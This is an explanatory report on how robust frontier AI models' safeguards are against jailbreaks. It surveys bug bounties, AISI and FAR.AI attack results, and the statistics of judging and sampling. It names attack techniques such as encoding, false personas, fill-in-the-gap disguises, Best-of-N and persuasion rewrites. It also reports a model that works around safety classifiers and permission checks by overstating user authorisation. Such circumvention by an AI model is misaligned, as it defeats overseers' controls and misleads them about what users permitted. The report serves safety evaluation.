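Anthropic had already seen testers break a safeguard that had an unbroken record. Fable 5's classifiers extend Constitutional Classifiers, which the company published in early 2025. In the first test, a private bug bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. But that prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a more permissive version and, for a week in February 2025, invited the public to try to get it to answer eight questions. Of 339 participants, four succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

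The two tests involved different versions of the system. The first result was accurate for a prototype that hardly anybody would have wanted to use, but a reader who applied it to the usable version would have overestimated that version's robustness. The comparison is possible because Anthropic also published the unfavourable result.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are a better guide to how long safeguards last against skilled attackers, because AISI has summarised its results for all the systems it tested, not only those it broke. Davies (2025) reported in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team at AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried. The team looks for universal jailbreaks that reliably produce accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a real project would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes vulnerabilities in every system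 tested.

Safeguards had nevertheless improved a great deal. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. He attributes the change to companies' investment in classifiers and special training rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public attack competition, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better, and a model's score on a science test explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

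The improvement was also confined to certain subjects. On one model, the team needed about five hours to jailbreak requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across the newest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that a safeguard is very robust on one subject even if someone has just published a jailbreak on another, and a reader who generalised from either would be mistaken.

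Davies calls time a rough measure. His team keeps improving its methods, so seven hours in late 2025 may be a bigger obstacle than seven hours would have been a year earlier. The seven hours is also how long specialists needed, and an amateur might never succeed. But seven hours is not much for a criminal group or a foreign government, and an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it until the developer notices.

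In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reports that AISI later found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version blocked the jailbreak.

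### The same attacks on four companies' models

Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, which can show progress but not whether the safeguards are good. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against the leading models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

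The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some disguise the harmful request as a gap to fill in a document, while others encode the text, give the model a false persona or add a follow-up question. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers tried each attack on requests from five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they tested every attack on eight requests per area and continued with those that worked at least half the time, first on 24 requests and then on the full 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

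| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Of the 1,500 attacks, 448 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 249 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tuned them to any model. Grok 4.5 stopped all ten of the expert's attacks that had been universal in biology against the previous Grok, but in each of the other four areas it did about as badly as its predecessor or worse.

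These differences are far too large to come from chance or a few judging errors. They are evidence that Google's and SpaceXAI's safeguards are weak, but not by themselves that either company was overconfident, because the study did not compare its results with the companies' claims. The results for Anthropic are consistent with its launch post, but the researchers tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after it had received the new classifier. They also found no universal jailbreak on the older Opus 4.8, so their test can't show whether Fable 5's safeguards are better than the older model's.

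The dollar figures are less exact than they look. The $58 is the average amount FAR.AI spent per universal jailbreak. For cyber threats on Grok 4.5, the average is $24, according to the organisation's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to make sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate that this would cost $206 on the same model and subject, or $954 if the attacker doesn't first weed out poor candidates with a quick check. The models rank the same under every method, but the estimated cost for this one case varies about fortyfold. All the estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

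The $14,000 figure is even easier to misread. If a universal jailbreak exists, the researchers are 95% confident that finding it with their search method would cost at least that much. An attacker using a different method might spend less. The team tested 1,500 static attacks and left out adaptive methods, including AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The announcement warns that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety".

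The results for GPT-5.5 show how much this omission could matter. FAR.AI tested that model at the end of June with the same 1,500 attacks and found no universal jailbreak, yet AISI's experts had developed one in only six hours. Even at very high consulting rates, six hours of work would cost much less than $14,000. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's updates in the meantime may explain part of the difference, but it is still a good reason not to treat a clean leaderboard result as evidence about skilled attackers. Similarly, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the trade publication Forkast reports that AISI found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that were potentially more severe than those known for Fable 5.

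In August 2026 the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its security leaderboard, which broadly agrees with FAR.AI's ranking. Companies that sell AI security have a commercial interest in such rankings, but F5 did not develop any of the models it ranked.

### Fable 5 and its successor

If no attack succeeds against either of two models, the test can't show which is more robust. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), who heads a laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used attacks that succeed more often and counted individual successes. The study first appeared in June 2026 with results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and Franco added Fable 5.1 after its release in September.

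Franco used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to child safety and attacked all three models in two ways. In the first, a search, an attacking model wrote several versions of each request and used the responses to develop the most promising ones. In the second, the attacking model rewrote each request once, without feedback, to make it persuasive, for example by appealing to authority. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

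| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, all subjects | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attack success rate, cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Share of attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The cybersecurity figures support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's new safeguards are substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Cybersecurity attacks on Fable 5 succeeded about a thirtieth as often as those on Opus 4.8. On misinformation, which the launch post does not list among the classifiers' subjects, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 21.7% of the time, the worst result of the three models. This fits Davies's finding at AISI that robustness depended largely on whether a company had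 invested in protecting a given subject.

Much of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. When it did answer, the search succeeded almost as often as against Opus 4.8. Franco argues that declining to answer is different from being robust. The distinction matters for forecasting, though it hardly matters to an attacker, whose attempt fails if it draws no answer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that deliberately blocked many harmless requests and promised to make them less strict, so anyone who expected the June results to last was relying on protection that the company intended to reduce.

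Fable 5.1 answered more often than Fable 5, and attacks on it succeeded three times as often overall. The additional answers cannot explain the whole increase, because persuasion also worked far better among the attempts it answered. On child-safety requests, however, the search succeeded about half as often as it had against Fable 5. Franco had to use a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may have inflated the success rates. He regards the direction of the change as better supported than its size. Nobody has repeated the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker.

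The order of companies can also change quickly. Grok 4.5 entered the F5 ranking at the bottom in August, but a later, undated version of the ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, lists a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, in third place. Any claim about robustness therefore applies only to one version at one time. For Fable 5.2, the newest of these models, the main public claim is still Anthropic's general statement that its safeguards are as robust as before.

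Some claims about autumn models concern what the model does unprompted. Anthropic reports, in the document that accompanied Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorised. This behaviour and a few related incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That figure counts only what the monitor noticed, so if it missed half of all incidents, the true rate would be twice as high.

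### Claims that somebody could score

Safety documents can also understate the danger that safeguards have to meet. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the risk report Anthropic had published in August and concluded that it understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating. If models improve faster than a developer says, its safeguards will have to contain more capable models sooner than readers expect. This is only one organisation's judgement of a single report.

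Whether developers are well calibrated about their safeguards is much harder to judge, because they rarely state a probability. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5, its statement on the export order, its account of the redeployment and its draft severity scale give none for a future failure of the safeguards. The company called it "likely" that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, but it set no date, so no amount of time without one can prove the prediction wrong. The 99% for Amazon's technique is a measured rate for an attack that the company already had. A scorable forecast would look more like "a 30% chance that an outside tester finds a universal cybersecurity jailbreak within 90 days", with a definition of *universal* and a person outside the company to decide the outcome.

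One such forecast would prove little, since an event with a 30% chance happens fairly often, but a series would be informative. If a developer gave each of ten releases a 10% chance of having a universal jailbreak, and testers found universal jailbreaks in five, either the developer was overconfident or the result was very unlucky. With accurate forecasts and independent outcomes, five or more of the ten releases would have a universal jailbreak in only about one in 600 such series.

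The June episode also gave developers a reason to avoid publishing such numbers. Anthropic had warned in general terms that jailbreaks would occur, but it still lost its most advanced product for more than two weeks over a bypass it considered minor. A company that publishes a 30% chance of a universal jailbreak might reasonably worry that officials would treat the forecast itself as grounds for an order.

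## How far do scoring and sampling errors distort measured robustness?

A judge's mistakes can move a measured attack success rate by tens of percentage points and make a safeguard look either stronger or weaker than it is. Sampling adds more error because many tests use only a few hundred harmful requests. Evaluators can estimate both errors and partly correct for them, but few publish the figures a reader would need to do so.

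### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

A judge can miss a genuine safety failure, or it can flag a harmless answer as one. Its *true positive rate* is the share of the attacker's genuine successes that it recognises, and its *false positive rate* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues combine the two in a formula. If an attack truly succeeds on a share α of requests, the measured rate will on average be:

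measured rate = true positive rate × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

The first product covers the real successes that the judge catches, and the second adds the failures that it mistakes for successes.

FAR.AI's judge provides realistic numbers. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts on 600 answers with labels from FAR.AI's own red-teamers. The judge missed 23.6% of the genuine successes, so its true positive rate was 76.4%, and its false positive rate was 2.3%. With these values, the formula gives:

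| True attack success rate | Average measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 9% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 39.4% |
| 90% | 69.0% |

The same judge therefore makes safeguards with a true failure rate below about 9% look weaker than they are, and those with a higher rate look stronger. A safeguard that stopped every attack would still appear to fail 2.3% of the time, so most of the failures counted in a very low measured rate may be judging errors.

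An evaluator who knows both error rates can estimate the actual rate by subtracting the false positive rate from the measured rate, then dividing by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For a measured rate of 30%, the corrected estimate is (30 − 2.3) / (76.4 − 2.3), or about 37%.

This correction works only if the judge has the same error rates in the test as it did when it was checked. FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of genuine successes in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity, so one correction for all subjects would be wrong for both. For the two weaker models, Timm and colleagues also chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers to label. Unflagged answers were probably much more common in the full test, and if so, the judge missed more than 23.6% of the successes there.

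A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every model. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems, each of which attackers beat exactly half the time. The judge scores 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet its measured attack success rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. On the first system, it detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%.

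Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, whose 2024 study Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, found that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe answers for harmful ones because of the distinctive way it gave them. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%.

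### Judges compared with people

The largest check on judges' false alarms is by Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five common attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests, and had an automatic judge called StrongREJECT screen the answers. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. They agreed with it on only 1,437, or about 22%. (The paper appears to attach its two percentages to the wrong groups, but its description of the ratings fits these counts.)

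Nearly four in five of these apparent failures were therefore false alarms, which would make the models' safeguards look much weaker than they were. The worst distortion came from Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. With so many tries, even a good judge is likely to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such error when it scores 1,000 harmless answers.

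Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. This lowered the rates of several attacks considerably. In one comparison, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest, so a developer who trusted the judge would have prepared for the wrong attack.

But this correction can only lower a rate. Nobody checked the answers that StrongREJECT classified as safe, so the corrected figures omit any genuine successes among them and may make the safeguards look too strong. The multiplication also lowers the rate too much when an attacker has several flagged answers to the same request. If each of five flagged answers had an independent 22% chance of being genuine, there would be a 71% chance that at least one was. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to collect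 several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

The "coin flip" in the title refers to four other judges, which were right only slightly more than half the time on a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers. Because the sample contains only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, it leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge would recognise. These judges would therefore do much better on a complete set of answers, but the result is still worrying for attacks that produce many borderline answers.

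Adding more judges helped little. On some kinds of request, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. This matters for studies such as Franco's, which counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Such a rule removes mistakes that only one or two judges make, but not those that most of them share, and it can discard real successes that only three judges detected.

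People can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues told raters to count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. That is a sensible way to test whether the model refuses, but it overstates the danger if many of the instructions are useless. FAR.AI's labellers counted an answer as harmful only if it gave specific, usable guidance, though they did not check whether the guidance was accurate.

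### What happens when the judge changes

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, kept the attacks and answers fixed and changed only the judge. They used Garak, a popular open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports how often they succeed. Most of its built-in judges follow simple rules, such as searching for phrases typical of refusals. The team compared these with a language-model judge on about 23,000 answers from three models.

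The language-model judge and Garak's own judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. In the "Misleading" category, they disagreed on 97%. The researchers then had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the categories with more than 5% disagreement. By GPT-5.2's verdicts, the language-model judge was right 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of 200 answers, so it was a fairly good stand-in for a human judge.

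Erez and colleagues report that scores can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge, but this is a possible range rather than an observed change. They took the share of answers on which the language-model judge and GPT-5.2 disagreed, then added it to and subtracted it from the measured rate. The real change is usually smaller, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 answers, and each flags 15 that the other passes, their success rates are the same.

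A test whose requests are not harmful can't measure robustness, even with a perfect judge. Chu and colleagues compiled 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the list, they found requests such as tips for using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% for that category on two OpenAI models, but those rates are weak evidence about the safeguards if most of the answers were permissible.

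### Rates that count different things

Two accurately measured rates may still not be comparable. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an older method called GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the newer method was counted as succeeding on a request if the best of 392 answers was harmful, whereas GCG had only one answer per request. With 392 tries, even a weak attack can achieve a high rate.

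Huang and colleagues attributed their attack's success to changing the settings that control how a model picks its words. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models and found that a single answer succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. More random settings helped mainly by making repeated tries more varied. In another experiment, they sent one model plain harmful requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues tested on the same model reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that some elaborate attacks achieve little more than repeating a plain request would.

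### Would the model have refused anyway?

When a filter screens requests to a model that has its own refusal training, either the filter or the model can stop a harmful request. Published results usually report only the combined effect, and readers may credit all of it to the filter. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026; not the team that tested pop-ups on web agents) measured the two effects separately. When the filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never sees the request, so an evaluator can count those messages and then count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses.

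The team tested a text filter called WildGuard in front of two open-weight models that can also read images, with 100 requests per test. The filter's share of the refusals depended almost entirely on what it got to read:

| What the filter reads | Requests the filter blocks | Requests the model refuses | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
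| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last of these situations can easily occur in a test, where the evaluator's files contain both the disguised request and the plain version, but it can't occur in a deployed product, where an attacker sends only the disguised version. The team started from the published code for another defence, which had a single field for the prompt and no way to distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. The researchers checked four other testing programs and a widely used benchmark and found several that stored the plain request where a defence could read it. They found no published result that this had inflated, so the hazard has been demonstrated but isn't known to have caused overestimation across the field.

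Testing a defence on the plain request, instead of the disguised text the attacker sent, can make it look much more effective than it is. With no filter, the disguised attacks succeeded 39% to 60% of the time. The WildGuard filter lowered this by 38 to 59 percentage points when it read the plain request, but by only 9 to 20 points when it read the disguised text. Another defence asks the model to check its answer and rewrite it if necessary. Its largest apparent benefit fell from 63 points to 3 when it received only the disguised text. The error did not affect a third defence, which rewords the incoming prompt several times. On one kind of attack, that defence cut the success rate from 57% to 2% under either procedure.

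A filter that accounts for a large share of refusals isn't necessarily useful. In a test with undisguised text, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent to Qwen3-VL, so it gets credit for every refusal in a simple count. But attacks on that model succeeded only 3% of the time without a filter. WildGuard could prevent at most those three successes, and the model would have refused most of the other requests anyway.

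The distinction matters most when somebody moves a filter to another model. One model and a text-only filter together refused 91 of 100 harmful requests placed in images, and the same model with a filter that could also read images refused all 100. These scores are close even though the text-only filter blocked nothing and the other blocked 99 requests before the model saw them. Pixtral, another model, often complied with such requests. Attacks on it succeeded about 60% of the time with or without a text-only filter, and 2% of the time with the filter that read images. To learn what a filter adds, an evaluator has to test the same model on the same attacks with and without it.

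### Chance and the choice of requests

Even if the judge makes no mistakes and everyone agrees on what to count, the result still depends on which requests happen to be in the test. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common collections contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests and that researchers often use a subset, sometimes as few as 40.

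If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the measured rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. With 20 successes in 40 requests, the interval runs from about 34% to 66%. If researchers repeated the test many times with newly drawn requests, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For a rate *p* measured on *n* requests, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*. Because of the square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many requests.

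Comparisons between safeguards are even less certain, because both rates contain errors. If attackers beat one safeguard on 50% of 150 requests and another on 40% of a different 150, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the safeguards may be equally robust. Evaluators can often reduce this margin by testing both safeguards on the same requests and comparing the results request by request.

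These calculations assume that requests are independent, but often they are not. Many test sets contain several wordings of the same request or several requests about the same weapon, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. Statisticians account for this by calculating an effective sample size. If requests come in groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* requests carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 150 requests made up of 30 ideas in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 50, and the margin of error around a rate of 50% grows from 8 to 14 percentage points.

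Repeated attempts can create the same false precision. In the coding test that Gray Swan ran on Claude Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded on 9.26% of 8,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points. But they covered only 40 scenarios, and in nine of them all 200 attempts failed. Even if the other 31 scenarios were equally vulnerable, their difference from those nine would widen the margin to about 1.6 points. The 31 almost certainly varied in vulnerability too, so the true margin for new scenarios of the same kind is wider than that.

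Repeating a test on the same requests reduces only the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Suppose attacks succeed half the time, and 60% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between requests and the rest from chance in the answers. Testing 100 requests once gives a standard error (the typical size of the error from chance) of 5 percentage points. Testing each of them ten times lowers it to 4 points, while spreading the same thousand attempts over 1,000 different requests lowers it to 1.6. Repetition still helps measure how much a model's answers vary, but adding requests is usually the better way to predict what happens on new ones.

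None of these intervals accounts for differences in how people run a test. Beyer and colleagues attacked one model with the same method under several reasonable setups, changing details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's parameters. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% without the standard system message. In another experiment, mishandling invisible space characters lowered the attack's success rate by 28%, which would make a safeguard look stronger. Other mistakes can make a safeguard look weaker. Widely used attack programs don't always exclude control characters that an ordinary user couldn't send, so they may count successes that would be impossible against a real product.

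*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a LessWrong post, reports that government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same mathematics test to the same model in late 2024 and got different scores. The institutes traced the differences to how each extracted answers from the model's output and to limits on the output's length. Safety tests leave more room for such differences because the judge has to interpret a long answer instead of checking a number.

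### What can a test without failures show?

If no attack succeeds, the usual formula for a confidence interval wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. A simple alternative is the *rule of three*. If each attack has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. An evaluator who sees no successes in 100 independent trials can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%.

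Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that none of 30 publicly known jailbreaks worked in an outside partner's test. If those 30 were a random sample of all public jailbreaks, the upper bound on the share that work would be about 10%, by the rule of three. Sending more requests with each of the 30 would do little to lower that bound, because it would add no new jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's test gives a tighter bound. None of its 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, so the rule of three gives a bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Including the other 500 would lower the bound to 0.2%, but an expert chose those by hand, and the rule requires a random sample.

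Timm and colleagues estimate that their 67 techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. If 0.3% of 100 million worked, there would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The test doesn't suggest there are anywhere near that many, and there may be none, but it can't rule them out.

The bound also covers only static attacks of the kind that FAR.AI sampled, because random draws from one collection provide no information about methods outside it. Adding another million static attacks would make the bound much smaller, but no more relevant to a skilled attacker who adapts.

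Judging errors loosen the bound further. With the judge's average error rates, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of the requests in an area would score about 69% and usually fall short of the 75% that FAR.AI required. The judge probably misses vague or partial answers more often than complete ones, so it may have been more accurate on the strongest jailbreaks. But its errors in this test mostly make the safeguards look stronger, and the 0.3% does not account for them. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks.

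### How often do benchmarks report their uncertainty?

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed, typically without a confidence interval. The 79% includes any benchmarks that reported a pass rate with an interval. Some benchmarks did publish intervals or repeat their tests, but the review gives no count of these.

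Researchers acknowledged some uncertainty for 198 of the 210 benchmarks, mostly in disclaimers. A reader who is warned that results may not generalise still doesn't know whether to expect an error of two points or twenty. When researchers took practical steps to address uncertainty, they mostly tried to make judging more reliable, for example by having several judges vote. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative rather than exact.

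A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content, about seven times as many. Requests about sexual content were also over a hundred times more common in a large collection of real chats, so by the proposed formula, failures on sexual content would be about 800 times as frequent in use. (The paper's table prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The formula doesn't account for severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than many explicit stories.

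### Benchmark choice and system design

Developers often test a model on its own and then build it into a larger system that splits up tasks or checks answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much this changes safety scores. It tested six leading models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work into steps. The main experiment, whose design Gringras registered in advance, produced 60,112 scored answers.

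The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. Benchmarks can differ this much without being faulty, because they measure different things. Models did much worse on sycophancy, where only about a third of their answers were acceptable. An overall safety score therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks go into it, and a developer could raise the score without changing the model by leaving out sycophancy.

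The 0.5% is also an average, and some of the individual effects were much larger. Two of the scaffolds barely changed the pooled scores, but one that divides each question among several copies of the model lowered them by 7.3 percentage points. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, changes that an average across all models would not show.

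The question format was part of the cause. When the scaffold divided up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies of the model saw an open question. When Gringras asked the same questions in both formats in a separate experiment, the open format raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. If he had used a keyword search to recognise refusals, four of five exploratory findings would have changed, and some would have reversed.

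These results concern only one part of robustness, whether a safety measure keeps working when conditions change. The benchmarks involve no attackers, so the results don't show how much a scaffold would weaken a safeguard against jailbreaks. Gringras also estimated how reliably a single score combined from the four benchmarks would distinguish safer models from less safe ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). His estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether such a score is nearly worthless or quite good.

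## How can failures too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

Evaluators can estimate how often such failures will occur by measuring how close a model comes to failing on each test request and extrapolating from the requests that came closest. In the best-documented trial, nearly three quarters of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But researchers have checked the forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and the forecasts assume that users' requests will resemble the test requests.

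Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models answer billions a day. If 1,000 independent requests produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, which still allows three million failures in a billion requests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to comply wrongly with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. Outside testers often can't run larger tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days instead of weeks before a release, and often share one connection that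 limits how many requests they can send.

A test can also include a dangerous request and still miss the failure, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small open-weight models. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request with randomness on, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

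Some of this increase may come from false alarms by the judge, a version of StrongREJECT. When Schwinn and colleagues checked StrongREJECT, most of its alarms were false, and even rare errors add up over 10,000 answers. But false alarms probably can't explain most of the result for Llama, because the same judge flagged so few of Olmo's requests.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues call the probability that a request produces a harmful answer its *elicitation probability*. A request with a probability of one in 10,000 and a request with a probability of one in a billion both look harmless in an ordinary test, but the first is 100,000 times more likely to produce a harmful answer. Their method uses the highest elicitation probabilities among the tested requests to forecast the highest one in a larger deployment.

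It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line that relates each score to *S*, the share of requests that score higher:

log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores. In a deployment of *n* requests, the worst should be about as risky as the top 1/*n* of all requests, so the evaluator sets *S* to 1/*n* and reads the score off the line: ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Converted back into probabilities, the line is a power law:

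−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*c*)

Here *C* and *c* are positive constants that follow from *a* and *b*. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in a thousand has one of 10^−4. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the riskiest request in 10,000 will succeed 1% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 will succeed 10% of the time. An evaluator who saw no failures in a test of a thousand requests could therefore forecast a serious failure.

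The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were.

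The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that errors this large made little practical difference, and the average error in the probability itself was below two percentage points.

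The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they more often made the model look less safe than it was. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest, were too low 72% of the time. An evaluator can therefore easily overestimate robustness by fitting a curve to typical requests and assuming that rare ones follow it.

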